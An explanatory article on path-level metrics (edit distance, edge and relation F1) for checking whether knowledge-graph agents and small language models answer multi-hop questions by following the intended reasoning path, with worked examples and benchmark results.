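# Path-level metrics for testing whether a language model's correct answers follow the intended reasoning chain

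## What a path metric compares, and why accuracy is not enough

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require combining two or more facts. Researchers use it to test whether language models can reason over what they know as well as recall it. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions with a correct final answer. Path-level metrics also score the reasoning steps, by comparing the steps in a system's record with those the dataset's makers intended.

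Most of this work relies on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of head entity, relation and tail entity. For example, the triple (Ada, father, Ben) is an edge from Ada to Ben with the label "father". A hop is one step along an edge, and a path is a sequence of edges in which each edge starts where the previous one ended. *HiddenPathQA* (Jo and Choi, 2026) represents a path of d hops as entities e₀, e₁, …, e_d connected by relations r₁, …, r_d, where every triple (eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, eᵢ) belongs to the graph. The relations alone, in order, form the relation chain. Many paths can share the same chain. In an example from *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the chain "married to, father of" fits Alice, Bob and Charlie, and it also fits any other family with the same relationships.

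Take the question "Where was Ada's paternal grandfather born?" and a graph with these three triples:

- (Ada, father, Ben)
- (Ben, father, Carl)
- (Carl, place of birth, Leeds)

Ada is the topic entity, which is the entity named in the question and the start of the path. Leeds is the answer. The three edges form the reference path, which many papers call the gold path, and its relation chain is father, father, place of birth. Real datasets contain similar questions. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?", whose reference path follows two father relations to the 5th Earl.

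### Four shortcuts to a correct answer

A system that outputs "Leeds" gets full marks for accuracy even if it doesn't go through Ben and Carl. If Ada is famous, her name and the town's may have appeared together in a language model's training text, and the model may produce the town from that association alone. Jo and Choi measured how well models answer from memory on their benchmark of 1,055 multiple-choice questions built from Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia. Two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini, answered without access to the graph and got 63.8 to 69.1% right. Jo and Choi then replaced the names of entities with meaningless tokens, keeping the relation labels and the names of general types. Accuracy fell to between 23.1 and 25.7%, about the same as always choosing option b (26.0%).

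That drop shows that the answers depended on knowing the entities, but not whether the models remembered each answer whole or put it together from remembered facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to separate the two. In a typical query, the model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, without writing down the year. They kept only queries whose topic entity and answer never occur together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, a stand-in for training data that they could not inspect. This left 7,232 queries. When the best models of 2024 knew the individual facts, they combined them correctly about 80% of the time if the linking entity was a country, but only about 5% if it was a year. So models sometimes work through intermediate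 steps that they don't write down. But by the same analysis, 85% of the queries in an earlier dataset could have been answered through shortcuts.

The graph itself can contain a shortcut past the intended path. An edge (Ada, paternal grandfather, Carl) would reduce three hops to two, and an edge from Ada to Leeds would reduce them to one. Jo and Choi found such a shortcut for the question "What disease can thalidomide help with?". The intended path has three hops: thalidomide interacts with the protein cereblon, the gene CRBN encodes cereblon, and CRBN has a genetic association with multiple myeloma. But Wikidata also has a single edge from thalidomide to multiple myeloma, labelled "medical condition treated". They discarded this question and all others where a single edge connects the topic entity to the answer. Their rule checks only the two ends of the path, so it would keep a question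 with an edge from Ada to Carl. Such composite edges are common enough that Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023) built a test set from them in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*; in their example, father followed by spouse implies mother. A direct edge is good evidence for someone who only wants the answer, but it is a problem when the question is supposed to test three steps of reasoning.

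Suppose that Ada's mother was also born in Leeds. A system that follows the path "mother, place of birth" then reaches the right town for the wrong reason. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2018), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping*, called such paths spurious. Their example concerns Barack Obama's place of birth: McCain endorsed Obama, McCain lives in the United States, and Hawaii lies in the United States. This path reaches Hawaii but gives no reason to think Obama was born there. The standard training scheme for graph-walking agents gave a reward of 1 for stopping at a correct entity and 0 otherwise, which reinforces a spurious path as much as a sound one. Lin and colleagues also noted that spurious paths usually outnumber correct ones, so an agent often finds them first and then keeps exploring in their direction. The Johansson query has the same weakness, since her country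 of birth is also the United States, and Yang and colleagues excluded such cases.

Multiple-choice questions add one more route to a correct answer, because the options can give it away. If a question asks for a place and the options are Leeds, Ben, 1912 and carpenter, only Leeds fits. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, 41% on the ten-option MMLU-Pro and 39% on the four-option MMLU. These figures prove that the options contain cues, but not that a model uses them when it can also see the question. Without this training, the same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

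A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not always relying on a shallow cue. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes guessing the odd one out (soda is the only drink in the list) from inferring the missing question (Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine suggest that the topic is recycling). *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from models' written reasoning. Jo and Choi guarded against the cruder cues by choosing wrong options of the same type as the answer. They also withheld the options from graph-based systems until the last step, so the options cannot influence the search for a path but can still influence the final choice.

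### Retrieved, executed and stated paths

An evaluator needs a record of a route to score it, and different systems produce different records. The retrieved path is the path a system fetched from the graph as evidence. In Luo and colleagues' method, a language model proposes relation chains, a search program fetches every path in the graph that follows them, and the model reads those paths before it answers. The search log records the retrieved paths exactly, but it doesn't show which of them the model relied on. The model might have read all three edges about Ada's family and still answered from memory.

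The executed path is the series of edges that a system followed. *Theseus in the Graph* (Hernandez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) treats question answering as navigation. An agent starts at the topic entity, follows one edge at a time, and gives the entity where it stops as its answer. The path therefore determines the answer, though the agent may have had poor grounds for choosing its edges. When a separate step writes the answer, the path may not fully determine it. Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) added a search procedure with such a step in *The Path Matters*. In every configuration they tried, the written answer was correct more often than the top-ranked path ended at a correct entity.

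The stated path is the path a model writes in its reasoning text, such as "Ada's father is Ben, Ben's father is Carl, and Carl was born in Leeds". A person or program has to match these statements to edges before comparing paths. The model may also have settled on Leeds before it wrote the text.

None of the three records is the model's internal computation, the numerical operations that turn its input into its output. A model can combine two facts internally and write only the answer, as the Johansson query requires, which leaves no path to score. Systems that output only a ranking of candidate entities also leave no path to score. The THESEUS study included three such systems and reports answer scores for them but no path scores. A path metric can establish path agreement, which is how close a recorded path is to the reference path. Testing causal faithfulness, which is whether the path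 produced the answer, requires experiments that change the path and check whether the answer changes too.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest way to compare two paths is to treat each as a set of items, either edges or relations, and count the overlap. Let S be the set from the system's path and R the set from the reference path. Then:

- Precision = |S ∩ R| / |S|, the share of the system's items that belong to the reference path.
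- Recall = |S ∩ R| / |R|, the share of the reference path that the system covered.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose that Ben, too, was born in Leeds, and that a system followed only two edges, (Ada, father, Ben) and (Ben, place of birth, Leeds). Its answer is correct, but it found the father's birthplace instead of the grandparent's. One of its two edges lies on the reference path, so precision is 0.5. It covered one of the three reference edges, so recall is 0.33 and F1 is 0.4.

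F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, which makes it useful for evaluating systems that retrieve many edges. A system that retrieved 20 edges, including all three correct ones, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.15. Their ordinary average is 0.575, but F1 is 0.26. Comparing sets ignores order, and comparing sets of relations also ignores entities, so the THESEUS benchmark adds measures that are sensitive to order or to entities.

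### From supporting facts to evidence triples

Scores of this sort began in reading comprehension, with text in place of a graph. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, paid crowd workers to write questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs, and collected 112,779 of them. The workers also marked the sentences they had relied on, the "supporting facts". In the main setting a system receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones, and returns an answer together with the sentences that support it. The joint score multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls before taking F1:

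- Joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision
- Joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall
- Joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

Yang and colleagues computed a joint score for the answer and supporting facts on each question, then averaged the scores. On the development set, their baseline model scored 58.28 for answers and 66.66 for supporting facts, but 40.86 jointly.

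The joint score is still in use. *Compiled Memory* (2026), which proposes a way to refine the instructions given to language agents, uses it as the primary metric but loosely describes it as the product of the two F1 scores. The two can differ. If the answer has precision 1 and recall 0.5, and the supporting facts have precision 0.5 and recall 1, joint F1 is 0.5 and the product is 0.44. An early version of the method generated lessons only about how to derive the answer. Answer F1 rose but supporting-fact F1 fell, so the answer score alone would have shown only an improvement.

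HotpotQA's questions turned out to need less reasoning than their form suggests. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a BERT-based model that processes each of a question's ten paragraphs separately and takes its answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one. The model cannot combine information across paragraphs, yet it scored 67.08 F1, when the best system on the public leaderboard scored 69.76. One question, for example, is about the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can answer without using any information about the reserve. Graduate students also scored nearly as well when one of the two relevant paragraphs was withheld. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, they scored 87.37 F1 with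 all the paragraphs and 82.06 without that one.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed multi-hop reasoning. The HotpotQA team had estimated that about 6% of the questions in their own sample needed only one paragraph. Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Min and colleagues took the irrelevant paragraphs into account, and 35 of their 100 questions were easy only because those paragraphs contained no other plausible answer. Whether a question is multi-hop therefore depends on the paragraphs supplied with it as well as its wording. Irrelevant paragraphs chosen to fool the single-paragraph model cut its score to 46.84, but retraining it on such paragraphs brought the score back to 60.10.

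Ho and colleagues designed 2WikiMultiHopQA partly in response. They objected that classifying sentences as supporting or not cannot test reasoning, and they asked systems to produce the reference path as a set of evidence triples. Their joint score multiplies together the precisions for the answer, supporting facts and triples, and does the same for the recalls. The dataset still allowed shortcuts. A single-hop model solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, and Ho and colleagues put the solved questions in the training set. A single-hop BERT reader scored 55.9 F1 on the dataset, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA.

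On "inference" questions, the type that includes the Earl of Exeter's grandfather, the baseline model scored 62.60 F1 for answers but only 2.85 for evidence triples, and it never produced a complete set of correct triples. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which accepts only one name for each Wikidata entity even when the entity has several. Ho and colleagues suspected that this was the main reason for low evidence scores. Human annotators also lost points, but far fewer. On a sample of 100 questions of all types, they averaged 75.63 for evidence, against 16.74 for the model. The triples came from a component that Ho and colleagues had added to an existing question-answering model, so the low score is good evidence that this component could not write out the reference path, but much weaker evidence about how the model found its answers.

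## Four measures of path agreement: the THESEUS benchmark

In the THESEUS benchmark, the path and the answer come from the same walk, whereas a component that writes out evidence triples can fail while the rest of the system answers correctly. Hernandez and colleagues let the agent take at most N steps, where N is the length of the longest reference path in the dataset, and do not tell it how many hops the question needs. In the main experiments, a search procedure collects 100 candidate paths per question and ranks them by the probability the agent assigns to each. The path scores are computed on the top-ranked path, and the entity at its end is the agent's first-choice answer. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which that answer is correct.

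### Edit distance and overlap

Two of the four measures are edit distances. The Levenshtein distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For sequences a and b, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of a and the first j items of b. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and for all other cases:

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

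Here c is 0 if the i-th item of a equals the j-th item of b, and 1 otherwise. The other two measures are F1 scores over sets, calculated as in the HotpotQA line of work. Writing P for the agent's path and P* for the reference path, the four measures are:

- Path edit distance = the Levenshtein distance between the edges of P and the edges of P*, in order.
- Relation edit distance = the Levenshtein distance between the relation chains of P and P*.
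- Edge F1 = F1 between the set of edges in P and the set of edges in P*.
- Relation F1 = F1 between the set of relations in P and the set of relations in P*.

An edit distance of 0 means an exact match, and an edge F1 of 1 usually does too. Two edges match only if their head, relation and tail all match, so the relation edit distance can't exceed the path edit distance. Neither distance can exceed the length of the longer path, so neither can exceed N.

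Ada's family shows how far the four can diverge. The reference path for her paternal grandfather's birthplace goes through Ben and Carl to Leeds. Suppose that Ben and Ada's mother were born in Leeds too. Four possible walks then score as follows:

| Relations followed | Final entity | Path edit distance | Relation edit distance | Edge F1 | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father, father, place of birth | Leeds (correct) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
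| father, place of birth | Leeds (correct) | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| mother, place of birth | Leeds (correct) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| father, father | Carl (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.67 |

Turning the walk "father, place of birth" into the reference path takes two edits: replacing (Ben, place of birth, Leeds) with (Ben, father, Carl) and adding (Carl, place of birth, Leeds). Turning its relation chain into the reference chain takes only one edit, adding a second "father". The walk's edge F1 is 0.4, as before, but its relation F1 is 1.0. Relation F1 compares sets, which hold each item once, so the two "father" steps in the reference count as one and both paths have the same set of two relations.

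An obvious fix is to count repeats. Both of the agent's relations would then match, giving a precision of 1, but they would cover only two of the three relations in the reference, giving a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. This problem is especially likely in questions about families, because tracing ancestors often means following the same relation twice.

Relation F1 also ignores order. "Father, mother" leads to a paternal grandmother and "mother, father" to a maternal grandfather, yet the two chains have a relation F1 of 1.0, even though their relation edit distance is 2. Ignoring order matters much less for edges, because each edge has to start where the last one ended. If a reference path never visits an entity twice, its edges can be walked from the topic entity in only one order.

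For edges, the more important difference between the two kinds of score is that edit distance counts mistakes, while F1 measures them relative to the path's length. If an agent gets only the last edge wrong, its path edit distance is always 1, but its edge F1 is 0.5 on a two-hop question and 0.75 on a four-hop question.

The walk that stops at Carl has the wrong answer but the best partial scores in the table, because it follows the intended reasoning up to the last step. Both shortcuts reach the right town but get most of the reasoning wrong. The Carl walk's edge F1 is also higher than its relation F1, even though relation F1 is meant to be the more lenient measure. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this can happen, again because repeated relations collapse into one.

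### Questions with several reference paths

Some questions have several correct answers, and some have several correct routes to one answer. One example in the benchmark is a question about the headquarters location of the organisation that employed the founder of Apple. Apple had more than one founder, and founders can have several employers, so the dataset accepts Cupertino, Palo Alto and Emeryville.

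For questions like this, the evaluation program starts at the topic entity and finds every path in the graph that follows the annotated relation chain. It then compares the agent's path with each of them and keeps the best result:

- Path edit distance = the minimum over all reference paths.
- Edge F1 = the maximum over all reference paths.

A walk through Steve Wozniak can therefore get a perfect score. If the only reference path went through Steve Jobs and a different employer's headquarters, the same walk would have a path edit distance of 3 and an edge F1 of 0. All the reference paths share one relation chain, so the relation measures don't require finding the best-matching path. For the same reason, best-match scoring gives no extra credit to an agent that reaches a correct answer through different relations, even when those relations justify the answer equally well.

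### Kinship and MQuAKE-ST

The benchmark has two datasets, one tiny and one large. The tiny one is based on *Kinship* (Hinton, 1986), which covers 24 people in two families with the same structure and twelve relations, such as wife, father and nephew. Hernandez and colleagues turned it into a graph of 112 edges. They listed the paths of one to three edges that visit nobody twice, dropped duplicates and paths that reverse direction between generations, and wrote a question for each of the remaining 780. A typical three-hop question is "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?", whose reference path goes from Penelope to Christopher, then to Arthur, then to Colin. All the one-hop questions went into the training set, and the test set has 101 two- and three-hop questions.

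The large dataset, MQuAKE-ST, comes from *MQuAKE* (2023), which tests methods for editing facts in language models. If an edit gives Britain a new prime minister, for instance, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. The questions came with annotated paths of two to four hops, which made them useful for testing navigation, but many were badly worded. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found 2,830 cases in the main part of the dataset where all three versions of the question left out part of the chain. In one case, the chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only for Mohler's religion.

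Faults like that would make a path score misleading, because an agent that followed a single edge from Mohler to his religion would answer the question as written but get an edge F1 of 0. Hernandez and colleagues therefore replaced the questions with hand-checked templates. They also needed a bigger graph, because the annotated paths alone formed 194 disconnected pieces. After adding facts from Wikidata and removing rare entities and relations, they had 38,516 entities, 665 relations and 724,141 edges. In one three-hop question, the agent has to find the headquarters of the institution that educated the founder of the fashion house Miu Miu. The reference path goes from Miu Miu through Miuccia Prada and the University of Milan to Milan.

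MQuAKE-ST has a single-answer version with 29,081 questions and a multi-answer version with 21,979. Both versions use their one-hop questions only for training. To check the reference paths, Hernandez and colleagues gave them to three language models along with the questions. The models answered between 90.9% and 99.7% of the single-answer questions correctly. This is good evidence that the reference paths contain the information needed to answer, but it doesn't rule out other good paths.

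The two graphs differ in how hard they are to navigate. On Kinship, an agent chooses among an average of 6.4 edges at each step of the reference path, and a random walk ends at a correct answer 9.1% of the time. On single-answer MQuAKE-ST, the agent chooses among 45 edges, and a random walk succeeds 0.56% of the time.

### A random walk and a shortest path for comparison

An average path edit distance of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing what an agent would score if it ignored the question. Hernandez and colleagues provide two reference scores. For the random walk, a program picks each step with equal probability from the available moves. It takes 100 walks per question and averages their scores. For the "shortest path oracle", a program receives the correct answers and takes a shortest route from the topic entity to any of them, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. It doesn't use the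 question or the reference path.

The question about Penelope shows how the oracle can miss the reference path. In Hinton's family tree, Arthur is Penelope's son as well as her husband's, so "son, nephew" leads from her to Colin in two edges. Compared with the three-edge reference path, this route has a path edit distance of 2 and an edge F1 of 0.4. Another two-edge route goes through Penelope's daughter Victoria, who is Colin's mother. It shares no edge with the reference path, so it has a path edit distance of 3 and an edge F1 of 0. The oracle's score on this question depends on how it breaks the tie between these two routes.

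An agent can score above the oracle or below the random walk. One that follows the wording of the question step by step gets a perfect score, which is higher than the oracle's wherever the intended route isn't the shortest. An agent that consistently takes wrong turns can score lower than the random walk.

Path edit distance can also make the random walk look worse than not moving at all. An agent that never moves has an empty path, and turning that into the reference path takes one insertion per edge, so its edit distance equals the reference path's length. *The Path Matters*, in which Hernandez and colleagues later tested language models on this benchmark, reports that reference paths average 2.513 edges on the single-answer MQuAKE-ST test. An agent that never moves would therefore score 2.513, far better than the random walk's 3.381, because the random walk adds wrong edges that have to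 be replaced or deleted. On Kinship, an agent that never moves would score 2.624, slightly worse than the random walk. Edge F1 is a useful safeguard because it gives such an agent 0 on every question.

### What the trained agents did

Hernandez and colleagues trained three existing graph agents on these datasets. The agents are small neural networks rather than language models, with between 4.4 and 10.3 million trainable parameters, and they choose among edges without generating text. A separate language encoder, BERT, converts the question into a vector, and its parameters stay fixed.

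MINERVA comes from *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017). It learns by trial and error from the standard 1-or-0 reward for its final answer. It takes a fixed number of steps, but it can use a step to stay where it is. The THESEUS evaluation removes these idle moves before scoring, so stopping early doesn't lower the score. MultiHopKG comes from Lin and colleagues, who warned about spurious paths and tried to discourage them by randomly hiding some edges during training. Hernandez and colleagues kept that technique but dropped the original method's partial rewards for plausible answers, so MultiHopKG also learned from a reward of 1 or 0.

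*SQUIRE* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2022) treats finding a path as a translation problem, in which a network turns a query into a sequence of relations and entities. Bai, Lv and colleagues had no reference paths, so they trained the network on paths found by random sampling or by rules mined from the graph. In THESEUS, SQUIRE was trained on the annotated reference paths. Its path scores on the test questions therefore measure how well it learned to imitate such paths, while MINERVA and MultiHopKG never received any information about the intended route.

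The results below are averages over three training runs. The random walk and the oracle have no Hits@1 because they don't rank answers.

| Dataset and agent | Hits@1 | Relation edit distance | Path edit distance | Relation F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kinship (N = 3)** | | | | | |
| Random walk | – | 2.401 | 2.546 | 0.259 | 0.128 |
| Shortest path oracle | – | 1.871 | 2.099 | 0.350 | 0.220 |
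| MINERVA | 0.941 | 1.894 | 2.172 | 0.440 | 0.281 |
| MultiHopKG | 0.918 | 2.257 | 2.416 | 0.273 | 0.164 |
| SQUIRE | 0.409 | 1.269 | 1.691 | 0.605 | 0.389 |
| **MQuAKE-ST, single answer (N = 4)** | | | | | |
| Random walk | – | 3.344 | 3.381 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Shortest path oracle | – | 1.418 | 1.670 | 0.503 | 0.380 |
| MINERVA | 0.880 | 0.588 | 0.831 | 0.825 | 0.718 |
| MultiHopKG | 0.722 | 2.626 | 2.948 | 0.343 | 0.198 |
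| SQUIRE | 0.604 | 0.454 | 1.322 | 0.841 | 0.462 |

On Kinship, MINERVA answered more questions correctly than SQUIRE (94.1% against 40.9%), but its paths scored worse, with an edge F1 of 0.281 against 0.389. SQUIRE beat the shortest path oracle on all four path measures, while MINERVA beat it on the two F1 scores and was slightly worse on the two edit distances. That shortfall is small compared with the variation between MINERVA's training runs, whose path edit distances had a standard deviation of 0.227.

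### How many correct answers came by another route

Hernandez and colleagues report averages, not the share of questions on which an agent followed the reference path exactly. But the averages put a limit on that share. Let p be the share of Kinship questions on which MINERVA's path matched the reference exactly. Those questions have a path edit distance of 0, and all the others have a distance of at most 3. The mean distance can therefore be at most 3 × (1 − p). Since the mean was 2.172:

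- 2.172 ≤ 3 × (1 − p)
- p ≤ 1 − 2.172 / 3 = 0.276

So MINERVA followed the reference path exactly on at most about 28% of the questions. It answered all of these correctly, because the reference path ends at the correct answer. MINERVA answered 94.1% of all questions correctly, so it reached the correct answer by a different path on at least about two thirds of all questions (0.941 − 0.276 = 0.665).

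Edge F1 also limits the share of exact matches, which can't exceed the average edge F1 because each exact match scores 1 and no question scores below 0. For MINERVA this gives 28.1%, almost the same figure as edit distance. For MultiHopKG, whose edge F1 was 0.164, it gives a stronger result than edit distance does. At least 75% of the Kinship questions had a correct answer and a path that differed from the reference.

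For SQUIRE the same subtraction leaves only 2%. Nearly all of its correct answers could have come by the reference path, but the averages don't prove that they did. For MINERVA on single-answer MQuAKE-ST, the averages give only a wide range. Its edge F1 of 0.718 means that at most 71.8% of its paths were exact matches. Any other path has an edit distance of at least 1, so with an average edit distance of 0.831, at least 16.9% of its paths were exact matches. Its share of correct answers by another route was therefore between 16 and 71%.

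Reporting exact matches directly would show how often an agent follows the whole reference path. *PokeMQA* (2023) took a similar approach with language models on MQuAKE, counting a question as solved only if the model's whole chain of intermediate answers matched the reference. Such a score is easy to interpret, but it gives an agent that misses only the last of four edges the same 0 as one that goes wrong at the start.

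A path can differ from the reference path and still be reasonable. Going from Penelope to her son Arthur and then to his nephew Colin is a sound way to answer the question about her husband's son's nephew, but it counts as a departure. The two-thirds figure for MINERVA therefore includes an unknown number of reasonable paths as well as spurious ones.

### Why the agents left the reference path

The training method most likely explains the departures. MINERVA and MultiHopKG learned from a reward that is the same for every path to the correct answer, the kind Lin and colleagues had warned about. *RANGER* (2026) and *Reward on Path* (2026) describe the same weakness.

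Kinship makes the problem worse because each family has only twelve people and relatives are connected in many ways. On MQuAKE-ST, where far fewer walks reach the answer, MINERVA's edge F1 rose to 0.718, even though its reward was still based only on the answer. The oracle's edge F1 was also higher, at 0.380 compared with 0.220 on Kinship, so even a route chosen without regard to the question overlapped more with the reference path. When fewer routes lead to an answer, rewarding the answer is more likely to reward the reference path too. But MQuAKE-ST also had many more training questions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

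Even on a large graph, a model can answer correctly without following the reference path. MultiHopKG answered 72.2% of the single-answer MQuAKE-ST questions correctly, but its average path edit distance was 2.948, worse than the 2.513 an agent would get by not moving. The edge F1 limit implies that it reached the correct answer by a path that differed from the reference on at least 52% of the questions.

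SQUIRE's results on the same dataset show why it helps to score edges as well as relations. Its relation edit distance was 0.454, the best of the three agents, but its path edit distance was 1.322. One early mistake can produce such a gap, because once the agent is at the wrong entity, every later edge differs from the reference even if the agent picks the right relation each time.

On the multi-answer version, the two edge measures ranked SQUIRE and MINERVA in opposite order. SQUIRE had the better path edit distance (1.323 against 1.438), but MINERVA had the better edge F1 (0.556 against 0.461). Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to path edit distance measuring ordered agreement and edge F1 measuring overlap. Extra steps are probably a bigger factor, since two walks of at most four edges can rarely share edges in a different order. If an agent takes four steps on a two-hop question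 and two of them are correct, the two extra edges raise its path edit distance to 2 but leave its edge F1 at 0.67.

All of these path scores average over both right and wrong answers. SQUIRE's edge F1 on Kinship includes the 59% of questions it got wrong, and some of those paths may have earned partial credit, as the walk that stopped at Carl did. MINERVA's includes very few wrong answers. The two scores therefore cover different mixes of right and wrong answers, and neither measures how an agent arrived at its correct answers. Jo and Choi report a separate score for correctly answered questions on HiddenPathQA, but the THESEUS results don't include one.

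High accuracy on Kinship also depended on how the questions were worded. The agents trained on questions like "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?", and Hernandez and colleagues tested them on variants such as "Who is Penelope's husband's son's nephew?", which names the relations in the opposite order. MINERVA's Hits@1 fell from 0.941 to 0.204, and its path edit distance rose from 2.172 to 2.496. MultiHopKG's path edit distance rose to 2.589, slightly worse than the random walk's 2.546. Rewording barely affected MINERVA on single-answer MQuAKE-ST, whose training questions were more varied. Its Hits@1 fell from 0.880 to 0.861, and its path edit distance rose from 0.831 to 0.846.

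## Small language models choosing one edge at a time

MINERVA, MultiHopKG and SQUIRE had to learn each graph from training questions. A language model can already read the question and the names of the relations, so it might be able to navigate the graph without such training. *The Path Matters* tested eight off-the-shelf models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on the THESEUS datasets, without changing their weights, and scored their walks with the same path measures.

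### One decision per step

At each step, a control program shows the model the question, the topic entity, the current entity, the path so far and a numbered list of the edges leading out of the current entity. For the question about Ada's grandfather, the first list would include (Ada, father, Ben). The model replies with the number of an edge and whether to stop after following it. It can also stop without choosing an edge. The program follows the chosen edge, and the entity where the walk ends is the answer. The walk is limited to three steps on Kinship and four on MQuAKE-ST, as it is for the trained agents.

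Here the program handles access to the graph and the model doesn't write an answer, so there are three main sources of error: choosing a wrong edge, stopping at the wrong time and replying in the wrong format. The model gets only one attempt at each decision. Hernandez and colleagues excluded DeepSeek-R1 because it did not reliably produce the required format. Many other systems that combine a language model with a graph also have the model search for evidence, discard candidates and write an answer, and a mistake in any of these jobs can produce a wrong answer.

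This setup doesn't isolate navigation perfectly. The program lists at most 100 edges on Kinship, where the graph is too small for the limit to matter, and 200 on MQuAKE-ST, where a well-connected entity may have more. A model can't choose an edge that the list leaves out. It can also still rely on memory, because the list shows where each edge leads. If Ben was born in Leeds too, a model that already associates Ada with Leeds might pick (Ben, place of birth, Leeds) as soon as it appears, and get the answer right without looking up the grandfather.

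### Accuracy and path agreement

In the main experiment, each model received one solved example before it started. The table gives results for Kinship and single-answer MQuAKE-ST. The last column gives the average number of decisions per question, for comparison with the average reference path length of 2.513 edges.

| Model | Kinship: Hits@1 | Kinship: path edit distance | MQuAKE-ST: Hits@1 | MQuAKE-ST: path edit distance | MQuAKE-ST: edge F1 | MQuAKE-ST: decisions |
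|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.941 | 0.208 | 0.894 | 0.362 | 0.883 | 2.545 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.822 | 0.446 | 0.824 | 0.520 | 0.843 | 2.438 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.911 | 0.158 | 0.728 | 0.680 | 0.790 | 2.604 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.683 | 0.614 | 0.666 | 0.955 | 0.716 | 2.849 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.554 | 0.842 | 0.373 | 2.001 | 0.489 | 3.337 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.436 | 0.832 | 0.351 | 2.227 | 0.561 | 3.965 |
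| Phi-4 Mini 3.8B | 0.347 | 1.446 | 0.297 | 1.521 | 0.513 | 1.751 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.337 | 1.307 | 0.173 | 2.322 | 0.410 | 3.349 |

On Kinship, Ministral 3 answered more questions correctly than Gemma 4, but Gemma 4's paths were closer to the reference. Kinship has 101 test questions, so the averages correspond to 95 correct answers and 21 edits for Ministral 3, and 92 correct answers and 16 edits for Gemma 4. Differences of three answers and five edits, from one run of each model, are weak evidence that either model navigates better.

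These totals also limit how many correct answers could have come from a path other than the reference. Every path that differs from the reference adds at least one edit to the total, and every wrong answer comes from such a path.

- Gemma 4 gave 9 wrong answers, which account for at least 9 of its 16 edits. At most 7 of its correct answers left the reference path.
- Ministral 3 gave 6 wrong answers, which account for at least 6 of its 21 edits. At most 15 of its correct answers left the reference path. At least one did, because 6 wrong answers can cost no more than 18 edits in walks of three steps.

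MINERVA and Ministral 3 both answered 94.1% of these questions correctly, but MINERVA's average path edit distance was about ten times as high (2.172 against 0.208). It reached the correct answer by a route other than the reference path on at least two thirds of the questions, compared with at most 15% for Ministral 3. Two differences probably explain most of this gap. Ministral 3 had not been trained with a reward for reaching the right person regardless of route. Also, a question like "Who is the nephew of the son of the husband of Penelope?" includes every relation on the reference path, so a model that understands English only has to follow them in reverse order.

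On single-answer MQuAKE-ST, which has 1,504 test questions, Ministral 3 leads on both accuracy and path agreement. By the same reasoning, combined with the limit from edge F1, it answered between 1 and 26% of all questions correctly by another route. The range for MINERVA, whose accuracy was nearly the same, was 16 to 71%. Ministral 3 also has the best scores of the eight on the multi-answer version. There it was slightly less accurate than MINERVA (84.9% against 87.4%) but had a much lower path edit distance (0.601 against 1.438).

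Among the weaker models, path edit distance partly reflects when a model stops. Phi-4 Mini's edit distance on MQuAKE-ST is much better than Llama 3.1's, but its edge F1 is lower. Phi-4 Mini made only 1.751 decisions per question, so it often stopped too early, while Llama 3.1 almost always continued to the limit of four. If nearly all of Llama 3.1's decisions added an edge, its paths were about 1.5 edges too long on average, which would account for most of its edit distance of 2.227.

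### The effect of one solved example

Hernandez and colleagues also ran the models without the solved example, which shows the available edges and the correct decision at each step of one training question. Ministral 3, Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 did better with the example on every dataset, in both accuracy and path edit distance. OLMo-3 did worse with it throughout. Granite 3.3 did worse with it on both versions of MQuAKE-ST, where it also took more steps.

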